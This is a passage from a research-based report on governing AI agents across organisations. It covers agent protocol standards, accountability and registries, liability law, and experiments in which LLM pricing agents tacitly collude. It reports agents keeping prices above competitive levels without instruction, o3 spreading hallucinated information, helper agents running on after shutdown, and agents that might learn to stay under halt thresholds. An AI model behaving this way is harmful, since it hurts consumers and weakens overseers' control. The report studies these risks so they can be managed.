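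In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. NIST aims to support industry's protocols and fund research on agents' security and identity, and began with consultations that ran into the spring. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks basic questions, such as how AI agents differ from other software agents and which standards exist for managing their access.

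The field is less divided than all this activity can make it look. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found "less direct duplication than you might expect" between the two bodies. Within the IETF, one group covers how publishers state how AI systems may use their content, while another covers how websites verify which bot is visiting. Many documents are also one person's idea, since anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts lapse after six months. *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026) proposes a replacement for the web's basic transfer protocol in agent traffic, but a draft like this is little evidence of what companies use. Real rivalry seems to be concentrated in the permission and payment layers, which also carry spending limits.

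### One purchase across two protocols

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that sends an agent to buy server hardware. They do not tie it to particular protocols, but it fits using A2A for bargaining and AP2 for payment. The dates, final price and disputed words below are additions to their example.

1. On Monday, the buyer's agent reads its spending limit, $20,000, from the company's access-management system. Neither A2A nor AP2 plays any part in this.
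2. The agent finds the seller's agent card, checks the signature and opens negotiations over A2A.
3. On Tuesday, it marks a quote "authorised", meaning that the price is within its limit. The seller's agent takes this as an order and reserves the stock.
4. The buyer's agent adds "deadline: 30 June", meaning that the servers must arrive by then. The seller's agent records 30 June as the shipping date. Both messages pass every format check, because the field contains a valid date.
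5. On Wednesday, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the access-management system. Nothing passes the change to the agent, which checked its limit only once.
6. On Thursday, the agents settle on $18,000. If AP2 receives a signed authorisation that still gives the limit as $20,000, the payment is valid and goes through.
7. The servers leave the warehouse on 30 June and arrive on 4 July. The buyer considers them late and the seller considers them on time.

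The company has spent $8,000 more than its manager allowed, even though neither protocol malfunctioned. The spending limit failed because the agent used an old copy of it outside the company. The errors over "authorised" and "deadline" came from *semantic divergence*, in which two agents use the same word or data field with different meanings.

These problems need different remedies. Checking the limit again immediately before payment would have stopped the overspending. Reid and colleagues also recommend that both agents confirm the terms in a structured form before they commit. That helps only if the form defines the terms precisely. If each agent repeats "deadline: 30 June" to the other, their forms will match even though they mean different things. "Delivered to the buyer's address by 30 June" would expose the difference.

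Structured forms catch missing information better than plain-language messages do. In another example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form, the empty field for the departure airport would have made the agent stop and ask. But a form doesn't reveal when two companies understand a completed field differently. A marketplace can prevent this by defining terms such as "deadline" for everyone who trades on it, but nobody can do so for the open web.

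### Counting translators and lost meanings

Agents that use incompatible protocols for the same job need a translator between them. Connecting six such protocols directly would take 15 two-way translators, one for each pair, and a seventh protocol would add six more. At the IETF's July session, Suhas Nandakumar complained of this "n-squared" growth in custom connections between agent frameworks. If each of the six protocols instead translated to and from one common format, six translators would be enough.

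Six protocols need fifteen translators only in the worst case, where every pair needs its own. MCP and A2A do different jobs, so a company can use both without translating one into the other. If the six were split into two competing protocols at each of three layers, three translators would be enough, one per layer.

The risk of losing an instruction's meaning grows as it passes through more agents. Suppose each handoff preserves the meaning 98% of the time. If handoffs fail independently and nobody corrects the errors, the probability that the meaning is intact after ten handoffs is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If a final check against the original request caught three-quarters of the errors, undetected failures would fall from 18% to less than 5%.

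Failures may not be independent, though. Suppose the handoffs are perfect but 2% of buyers define "deadline" differently from everyone else. Then 98% of orders are understood as the buyer intended, whether the chain has two handoffs or ten. Shortening the chain would reduce random errors but not this disagreement, which only a shared definition can remove.

### Duties that no standard assigns

Some safeguards work only inside the organisation that set them up. The buyer's access-management system can block a purchase within the company, but it cannot recall an order that another company has accepted. Speakers at the IETF session gave the example of a traveller who says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". That instruction has to pass through several companies' agents and stop only some of their work. The speakers argued that the web's existing protocols do not handle this kind of partial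 cancellation. Pamela Dingle added that it is easy to start a session between agents but hard to revoke one, especially if an agent is no longer available.

Translators create a further problem when one protocol has a field for a spending limit and the other does not. A translator can drop the limit, put it in a comment that the receiving agent may ignore, or refuse the transaction. Only refusal is safe, but a developer who wants the connection to work has a reason to choose another option. The people who maintain the two protocols are not responsible for the translator, and each company may assume that the other has tested it. The translator may also stop working properly after an update to either protocol, such as MCP's in July, unless someone is assigned to maintain it.

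Other duties go unassigned because each standards group keeps its scope narrow. DAWN leaves identity and trust to others. The agentproto proposal left identity to two other IETF groups, and Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that those groups work on temporary credentials. After an agent's session has ended and its credentials have expired, an auditor still needs to know who was responsible for it. A system can follow every relevant standard and still have nobody responsible for telling a seller that a buyer's agent has lost its authority. Narrow scopes are still sensible, since a group that takes on too much may not finish any of it.

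For each link on the map, the assessor can write down who can withdraw permission, who must inform the other side, who maintains any translator and who keeps the record. If any entry is blank, a problem could continue at that link because everyone expects someone else to stop it.

The buyer could have stopped the server purchase on Wednesday or Thursday, so it was not an uncontrolled outcome. An uncontrolled outcome could arise if 500 buyers' agents each marked several sellers' quotes as "authorised" while comparing prices. The sellers' agents would reserve stock for every authorised quote and order more from the factory. No buyer would know about the others, and each seller would see only healthy demand. A shortage and then a glut would follow because the buyers' and sellers' agents interpret "authorised" differently, and no single company would have the information to recognise the problem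 in time. This scenario is hypothetical, and none of the works discussed here documents a real case like it.

### What researchers have measured

There is little evidence on failures between different protocols. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination, such as agents withholding information, not asking for clarification or acting against their own stated reasoning. They use the figure to discuss systems that one organisation governs, so it is weak evidence of what happens between companies. It is also a share of failures, not of handoffs, so it cannot replace the 98% in the calculation above.

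Engineers' reports support the same conclusion but are less systematic. GitHub's engineers, whom Reid and colleagues quote, blame unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability". The Agentic AI Foundation says that before A2A, companies in finance and supply chains had to write new integration code for every pair of agents. That is plausible, but the foundation promotes A2A, and its account describes the work of building connections, not how often they fail.

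None of this work compares purchases that cross two protocols with purchases that use only one. A company could make this comparison by writing down what each term should mean, sending the same few hundred test orders by both routes, and counting how many arrive with the right limit and delivery date.

### The case against a single standard

A common standard would remove the need for many translators, but it could also lock in early mistakes. At the IETF session, Grace Rachmany suggested that what others called fragmentation could be early experimentation, and asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. MCP's history gives some support to her concern. Its maintainers removed sessions from the protocol less than two years after its launch, which might have been much harder if a formal standard had required them. But developers who built on the old version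 now have to adapt, and the two versions may coexist for some time. Frequent changes to a common standard can therefore bring back some of the fragmentation it was meant to end.

A shared standard also means that one flaw can expose every agent at once. Suppose each protocol has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If all agents use the same protocol, there is a 5% chance that all of them are exposed. If they divide evenly among six protocols with independent flaws, the chance that at least one protocol has a flaw rises to 26% (1 − 0.95⁶), but each flaw exposes only a sixth of the agents. The expected share of exposed agents is 5% in both cases. With six protocols, failures are more frequent but usually smaller, which makes them easier to contain.

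That comparison overstates the benefit of variety, because six protocols divide the attention of the people who look for flaws, and the translators between them can have flaws of their own. But a widely used protocol is not necessarily secure. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* recommends adopting MCP but warns of weak credentials, software vulnerabilities and inconsistent implementations.

Whoever controls a common standard has power over everyone who depends on it. The Agentic AI Foundation presents its neutral governance as protection against any single vendor, and its members include direct competitors. But a company with a large enough product can set a standard by releasing it first. PPC Land's *Chrome's WebMCP could end AI agents' pixel parsing nightmare* describes Google as going ahead unilaterally with WebMCP in Chrome while the specification was still a draft. Brosset stresses that Microsoft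 and Google are developing it together through W3C. Even on that account, two browser makers have a head start over everyone else the standard will affect.

A common standard matters most for safeguards that fail unless both sides interpret them the same way. A stop signal, for example, is of little use if half the agents that receive it cannot interpret it. The same applies to an agent's identity and owner, its spending limit, the withdrawal of permission, dates and units, and the identifier that links one company's records of a task to another's. Brian Trammell argued at the IETF for a similarly small set, limited to the minimum building blocks that agents need, including an identifier that travels with the task.

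Variety is more useful where companies do not have to match each other and benefit from failing at different times. Different software can implement the same protocol, so one programming error does not affect everyone. Companies can also use different monitoring tools, directories, negotiating methods and underlying models. Payment needs some variety and some standardization. Several ways of moving money can compete without much harm, as long as they all express the payer, the limit and the terms of cancellation in the same form.

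## Establish who can see, authorise and answer for what agents do

A map of connections does not show who can inspect an agent, who authorised its actions or who must answer for the result. The governance of agents can be "opaque" in three ways. Outsiders may be unable to learn how an agent works, one organisation may be unable to see what another's agents did, or it may be unclear who sets the rules of the platform where the agents meet. These problems need different remedies, since a company can publish a thorough safety report on its agent and still refuse to show a trading partner the agent's logs.

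### What developers publish about their agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for public information on 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. For each agent, they tried to fill in 45 fields covering the product, the company behind it, its technical capabilities, its autonomy, its interactions with other systems, and its safety. They read documentation, websites and research papers but did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but sent substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

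They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), and none for 56% of the 240 fields on safety. The share of safety fields without information was highest for platforms on which businesses build their own agents (66%) and lowest for chat assistants with tools (44%). They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and found documented third-party testing for only 3.

Some of the gaps make it hard to recognise an agent. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no default practice of telling people they are dealing with an AI. Only 7 publish stable technical details that websites can use to verify them, and 6 present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its web requests so that sites could check where they came from.

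An empty field means the public cannot find the information, but the company may still have run the test. A business customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. The index also leaves out agents companies build for internal use, about which outsiders probably know even less. Sometimes no single party has all the information. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool for building agents but cannot anticipate every use its customers make of it, and those customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

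### What one organisation can see of another's agents

Each organisation's logs, identity records and monitoring stop at its own boundary, which Reid and colleagues call *cross-organisational opacity*. This obstructs *attribution*, the tracing of an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions caused it. Attribution can fail because records are missing or impossible to join up, or because complete records still leave it unclear which step was decisive. It can also fail because no step was decisive and the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this last case *diffuse causation*.

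Better records help with the first two problems but not with diffuse causation. Even with full logs from both sellers of the fly book, an investigator could attribute the price spiral only to the two of them together.

Tracing an agent to its principal can also fail. Several agents may share one account, or one agent may serve several people without recording whose request it was acting on. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but the researchers found only about 17,000 human principals, an average of 88 agents each. *Operational Agency* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues that an agent on such a platform can absorb strategies from thousands of others, and that its harmful acts may then be impossible to trace to any one person's choices.

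For marketplaces and other shared environments, Reid and colleagues propose a common identity system and a joint log in which each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions. As with signed agent cards, the signature shows that nobody has altered the record, but not that it is true. Alteration was a real risk on Moltbook, which at one point let people edit any existing post without authentication. An investigator who retrieved a post after an incident might not have seen what the agents had read.

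### Who sets the rules where agents meet

In a shared environment, either the participants agree on the rules or a single operator sets them. AI Village, a long-running experiment with AI agents, has an operator. Reid and colleagues report that the operator eventually banned o3, an OpenAI model, after "months of repeatedly spreading hallucinated information". The ban worked, but it came after the damage and applied only within the Village.

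Companies can disagree about whose rules apply to agents on the open web. Perplexity's browser, Comet, contains an agent that acts on websites for its user. Perplexity argues that such an agent works like a human assistant and need not obey robots.txt, the file where website owners state what automated visitors should not access. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent, according to Staufer and colleagues. They point out that robots.txt was made for programs that index the web and gives website owners and agent developers no way to negotiate terms.

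For each platform, an assessor should find out who can change the rules, how much notice they must give and how the owner of a suspended agent can appeal. Some secrecy is justified. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact thresholds that trigger an automatic halt, since agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. But participants should still know who sets the thresholds, and someone other than the operator should be able to check them.

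### Whose authority an agent acts on

*Authorisation* means ensuring that an agent has a mandate from its principal for what it does. Delegation between agents can defeat this, a problem security engineers call the *confused deputy*. Suppose a scheduling agent without permission to issue refunds asks the billing agent to issue one, and the billing agent complies because it takes the request to be legitimate. Each agent had technical permission for what it did, but no person approved the refund. Language models are prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

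Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent in a chain narrower permissions than the one before it, and rechecking authority at every sensitive action. They also warn about helper agents that keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. A shutdown should therefore pass down the chain, and helpers should have a time limit in case the shutdown does not reach them.

Withdrawing authority is harder between organisations, because no central service can notify everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts an hour and the agent acts once a second, the agent could still take up to 3,600 actions after its principal withdraws authority. A shorter life reduces that number, but an agent that runs for weeks must then renew its credentials constantly.

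### How identifiers, monitoring and logs would work

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to make agents easier to observe. One is an *agent identifier*, a mark attached to what an agent produces, such as a header on a web request or a watermark in an image. It can show only that some agent was involved, or it can point to a particular agent and a card describing its permissions, user, developer and deployer. A regulator that receives reports of a financial scam could use the identifier on the transactions to find the agent's card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

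*Real-time monitoring* checks actions as they happen and can block them, without requiring anyone to store the data. By combining information from many agents, a monitor could detect a pattern that no single agent shows, such as prices that move together. But it can catch only problems that are recognisable immediately.

*Activity logs* help with problems that people notice later. A deployer can record everything its agent receives and produces, while a tool provider can record only the requests to its tool. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that software can be built to keep detailed records automatically, which makes agents easier to follow than human representatives in some ways, though they also act too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

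These measures work best when a company runs the agent as a service. People can also run agents on their own machines using downloadable models, and Reid and colleagues point out that nobody is in a position to issue identities to those agents. The web once had a similar problem with the certificates that secure connections to websites. Let's Encrypt largely solved it by issuing certificates free and automatically, but agents have no equivalent.

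### What registries add

A registry connects an identifier to a person or company that can be held legally accountable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Werbach for several levels of registration, modelled on company law. The basic level gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard level also records its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how autonomous it is, and offers the deployer legal protections to encourage registration. The EU already requires registration, but only for uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which probably excludes most agents. The requirement also doesn't ensure that an agent behaves as its entry describes.

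Other countries differ in who would keep the register. According to *AI Identity* (2026), Singapore's Cyber Security Agency requires organisations to maintain their own registries of trusted agents, while the United States has no federal law on AI identity. China is building central systems. In June 2026 it published seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find each other and work together (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). Chinese guidance also calls for a central platform for looking up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

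He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national identity system that they helped build and that was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. It divides the information needed to identify an agent's owner between two government bodies:

1. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person's identity but does not know which agents the person has.
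2. The State Information Center links each agent to a pseudonym but does not know whose pseudonym it is.
3. Businesses that deal with the agent receive neither piece of information.
4. To name the owner, a legal authority must compel both bodies to disclose what they hold.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the separation depends on organisations and procedures, and that nothing mathematical prevents the state from combining the two halves improperly. The named owner may also be a front for somebody else, and a service can choose to accept requests from agents that present no credentials. They describe the design but do not measure how it works in use.

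### The objections

If people hand much of their business to agents, records of what the agents do will also reveal a lot about their owners' lives. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such records for surveillance, and that watching agents may be easier than watching people because so much activity passes through a few deployers. They suggest giving most users of the data only totals or anonymised records, and releasing names only to those who show a compelling need. More detailed records sharpen the conflict between oversight and privacy. According to He and colleagues, identifying an agent at every request strengthens attribution, but it also lets a service link all of that agent's requests over time.

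Agents' messages are much easier to store than to review. If each of the 2.7 million messages in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run were five kilobytes, the whole log would be about 13.5 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. Reading it at ten seconds per message would take one person 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. An investigation would have to rely on software, as OpenAI's supervision of the run did, and could miss whatever the software missed.

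Registries also concentrate power. If every marketplace requires registration, whoever runs the registry can shut a company out of all of them by refusing or cancelling its entry. He and colleagues argue that the right design depends on whether people have more to fear from the state or from private companies. Their system relies on the state to protect owners from companies. The EU's digital identity wallet instead leaves credentials with users, who decide what to reveal each time. Chan and colleagues want more research on the harms before any of their measures are adopted.

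A marketplace can require each agent to have a named owner and keep that name from other traders unless there is a dispute. For incidents inside the marketplace, this gives most of the benefit of a national registry, so an assessor does not have to wait for one. A company that objects to the requirement can trade elsewhere.

### A harmful order through four firms

Suppose a drinks company in the EU needs citric acid. Its agent orders "500 kg, food grade, by Friday" through a broker. The broker's agent converts the order to a catalogue code that specifies purity but not grade. The distributor's agent picks the cheapest stock with that code, and that stock is industrial grade. The carrier's agent moves the delivery to Thursday night, when nobody at the factory checks incoming goods. Contaminants in the acid make the company's customers ill.

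| Firm | Record it holds | Who may demand it without going to court | Where the record stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks company | The original order and the accepted delivery time | Its own managers; food safety authorities | The message to the broker |
| Broker | The order it received and the code it sent | The drinks company, if their contract allows audits | Why its agent dropped the grade, unless the agent logged its interpretation |
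| Distributor | The code it received and the stock it chose | The broker, if their contract allows audits | It never received the words "food grade" |
| Carrier | The booking and the change of time | The distributor, which hired it | It does not know what the acid is for |

The drinks company's record shows a correct order and the distributor's shows a correct delivery. Only the broker's record shows where the grade disappeared. If the broker deletes its logs after 30 days and the illness takes two months to trace, that record will be gone by then. The company that hosts the broker's model may have had another copy, but some business customers pay for services that keep no lasting logs. Chan and colleagues mention one such arrangement at Google, where logs lasted 72 hours.

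EU food law has long required food businesses to know who supplied their ingredients and which businesses bought their products, and to tell the authorities on request. That rule helps investigators trace the acid, but it does not require anyone to keep the messages in which one agent turned "food grade" into a catalogue code. A similar rule for agents could require each firm to keep the instruction it received and the one it passed on for as long as the harm might take to appear.

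### Who is liable when many contribute

*Agency law* governs when one person's acts bind another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The drinks company therefore cannot escape its order by saying that software placed it.

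It is less clear what happens when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. A principal is generally bound by a human representative's actions if the other side reasonably believed the representative had authority. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes borrowing a different rule, under which an employer may escape liability when an employee abandons the job for their own purposes. Courts would use the agent's log to find where it departed from its task. If courts accepted this approach, a deployer with poor logs would have trouble showing that its agent had departed from the task.

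*Product liability* makes producers pay for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. The customers who fell ill can claim against the drinks company on this basis in the EU and the UK, and most US states have similar rules for food. The customers do not have to show which agent made the mistake. The company then needs the logs to recover its money from the other firms, so the broken trail in this case is mainly a problem for the firms rather than for the victims.

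Claims against the makers of the agents are less certain. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and a court can presume that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates online software, and it is still unsettled whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical object. US rules vary by state. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but this does not settle how several defendants should share the cost.

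To prove *negligence*, a claimant must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly and one of them hit a third man in the eye. The Supreme Court of California held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords let workers with an asbestos-related cancer recover damages from employers who had wrongly exposed them, though nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease.

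Those rulings would help if several firms had deployed agents carelessly and no one could tell which agent did the damage. But every defendant in both cases had been at fault, so the rulings would not help with diffuse causation, where each firm took reasonable care and the harm came only from the combination of agents. A claimant could argue that connecting an agent to a market without testing how it would behave among other agents was careless, but that argument will be weak until such testing is normal practice.

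The type of loss also matters, because product liability covers injury and property damage, and negligence law in the UK and US usually does not compensate purely financial losses. A shopper who overpays because agents have pushed up prices would probably have no claim under either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a proposal for courts to make developers give up profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense, which might cover some of these cases. It also notes that no established legal doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents.

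### Authorised bargains and unauthorised terms

Even perfect records and clear liability would leave one problem unsolved. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes it using Thomas Hobbes's distinction between the actor, who makes an agreement, and the author, who gave the authority and is bound by the result. An AI agent that buys or books within its instructions fits this distinction well, so every bargain has an author. But when thousands of agents bargain with each other, they settle on going prices, standard terms and ideas of what counts as a serious offer, which nobody authorised but which limit what everybody's agent can agree to.

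No one authorises the price of wheat in an ordinary market either, and most people would not want anyone to. Such a price can be useful because it reflects what many buyers and sellers are willing to accept. A term can't be illegitimate just because no one authorised it, or almost every market price would be illegitimate too.

Ordinary markets have protections that a market of agents might lack. People can usually see what others pay and take their business elsewhere. Public bodies can also change terms that no single firm controls. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, for example, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, even if every company in the industry uses it.

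An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the first protection may weaken. In December 2025, Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees for a week. Some runs randomly gave each person a stronger or a weaker model. Baronchelli reports that people with the stronger model got better prices as both buyers and sellers. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 in one simulated run with the stronger model and $38 in another with the weaker one. Yet people with the weaker model rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as the others did. A seller who never sees the higher price has no reason to complain or to look for a better agent. The participants all worked for one company, however, and two sales of one bike are too few to show how large the gap usually is.

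Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms, and would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in markets. Baronchelli's test for a harmful outcome is "can you reach someone with the authority to put it right?" An assessor can apply it to each term the agents share, such as a standard cancellation fee. A marketplace operator could probably change the fee for everyone, but on the open web each firm can change only its own, and may lose money if it does so alone.

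## Check for price coordination, depleted resources and market feedback

Agents can harm other people, or each other, even when each one does exactly what its principal asked. Researchers have studied this most in pricing. In *tacit collusion*, sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message between them. An agent told only to maximise profit could start doing this without its owner's knowledge, and competition law is poorly suited to dealing with tacit collusion because it mostly targets agreements.

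### How simple learning programs kept prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used *Q-learning*, a form of trial and error. Each one kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices that both sellers had charged in the period before. With 15 possible prices, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated one entry:

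new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this period + discounted value of the best choice next period)

The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimates. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

Customers in this market buy from one of two sellers or buy nothing. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from the first is

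e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 2 is the quality of each product, 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to customers, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each seller sets its most profitable price given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, and with 100 potential customers each earns 22.29 per period. A monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 on each.

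Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by where profits fell between these two levels:

profit-gain index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. Two programs averaged 0.85, which corresponds to a profit of 32.03 each (22.29 + 0.85 × 11.46). The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

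High profits could mean that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched how its rival responded. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods.

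Profits calculated from the demand formula show why this discourages cheating. At a price of 1.78, each seller earns 32.3 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.60 earns 35.5 for one period, a gain of 3.2. In the next period both sellers charge about 1.54 and earn 25.0 each, which is 7.3 less than before the cut, and the cheater loses more while prices recover. In over 95% of cases the punishment made the cut unprofitable. When the researchers set the programs to give much less weight to future profit, the index fell to 0.16, which is consistent with the threat of punishment holding prices up.

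In a typical setting, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. That gave critics good reason to doubt that firms would ever see this in practice.

### Language models collude within 300 periods

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave short notes for itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer. In runs of 300 periods, the agents reached prices well above the competitive level.

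The wording of the instructions strongly affected profits. Both versions made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the agent should avoid "actions which undermine profitability". The other suggested trying risky or aggressive options and added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A shopkeeper could pick either version without thinking about competition. Over 21 runs with each, the first produced profits close to the monopoly level, while the second produced an average profit of 28.62, an index of about 0.55.

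The agents' notes suggest a reason, since agents given the first prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

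There is less evidence that these agents punish each other. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, agents with the first prompt cut theirs by an average of only about 0.01 in the next period. The Q-learning programs responded with cuts of about 13%. The language models may keep prices high mostly to avoid starting a price war, and they could do this without having been punished before.

### Newer models and mixed markets

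In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average profit was 27.19, so the index was

(27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.43

The newer model therefore colluded less than GPT-4 had under the same instructions, but it still did not compete fully. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found much the same with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but the results were further from monopoly than GPT-4's. A warning in the prompt reduced the overpricing but did not eliminate it.

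The main criticism of these experiments is that the sellers are too alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one feature of the sellers at a time, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made sellers more or less patient by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter horizons.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
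|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these differences weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

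Whether four sellers collude evidently depends on which model they use, so a market with four or more sellers cannot be assumed to be fairly safe. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Four Claude agents reached an index of 0.79, four Gemini agents 0.72 and four DeepSeek agents 0.24.

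Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets they were built from, because Gemini opened with the highest price. Markets that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude lowered its price when its rivals did. Gemini also earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets, because they priced a few cents below it and took its customers. An investigator who looks for the seller with the biggest gain could therefore miss the one that raised the price.

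GPT agents had an index of zero or less in Lee's experiment, but they were not competing. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where so many customers stopped buying that profits collapsed. If all four sellers in this market charged 2.75, the index would be about −0.07. That would look like healthy competition, even though customers would be paying about twice the competitive price of 1.33. An assessor therefore needs to measure prices as well as profits.

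How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods in a market where the seller with the lowest price gets every customer. Agents that saw the full price history and chose one price each period could keep prices high. Other agents received a summary of past results and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, every 25 periods. When these agents faced each other, their prices moved towards the competitive level. Checking only the model and the prompt is therefore not enough, because two firms using the same model could get opposite results if the software around it differs.

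### Whether this happens in real markets

The best field evidence comes from the German petrol stations, whose margins rose by 28% where two local competitors both used pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. In the working-paper version, they reported no change in two-station markets where only one station adopted the software. This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helps each station judge demand better, because then a single adopter should also gain.

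Other evidence is more ambiguous. Brown and MacKay show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) that simple algorithms that react to rivals can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium, so high prices do not prove collusion. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* describes an analysis of Amazon in which algorithms pushed prices up more where shoppers compared many products. Ron Berman, a marketing professor at Wharton, points out that advertising matters more for products such as toothpaste. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, mentions only a few real-world studies and finds no consensus.

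None of the field studies covers language models. Some companies now use generative AI in pricing, including Delta and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, but Keppo and colleagues say that such systems are too new to have produced public data on a useful scale. The laboratory results show that these agents can keep prices high without instructions to do so, but not how often this happens among real sellers, whose costs change and whose competitors come and go. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave at random, the index fell below 0.60. But real agents may also be able to communicate. Fish and colleagues mention a test by Andon Labs in which language models could message each other and used this to collude.

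A firm could end such collusion by changing its agent's instructions, but it would first have to notice the collusion, which looks like good profits from inside the firm. Asking the agent would not help either, as GPT-4's response to Fish and colleagues was that it would not help sellers collude. A marketplace operator or regulator is better placed to detect collusion because it can compare sellers. The CMA is already screening for algorithmic collusion, and it can sometimes remedy the effects through a market investigation without proving an agreement.

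The warning sign of price coordination is a margin over cost that rises only after the last major competitor adopts an agent. If the margin rises then, the assessor can briefly cut one seller's price in a simulated copy of the market. Under competition, rivals have no reason to return to the old price together. If they also lower their prices and then raise them back, they are behaving as Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

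### When one side has the better agent

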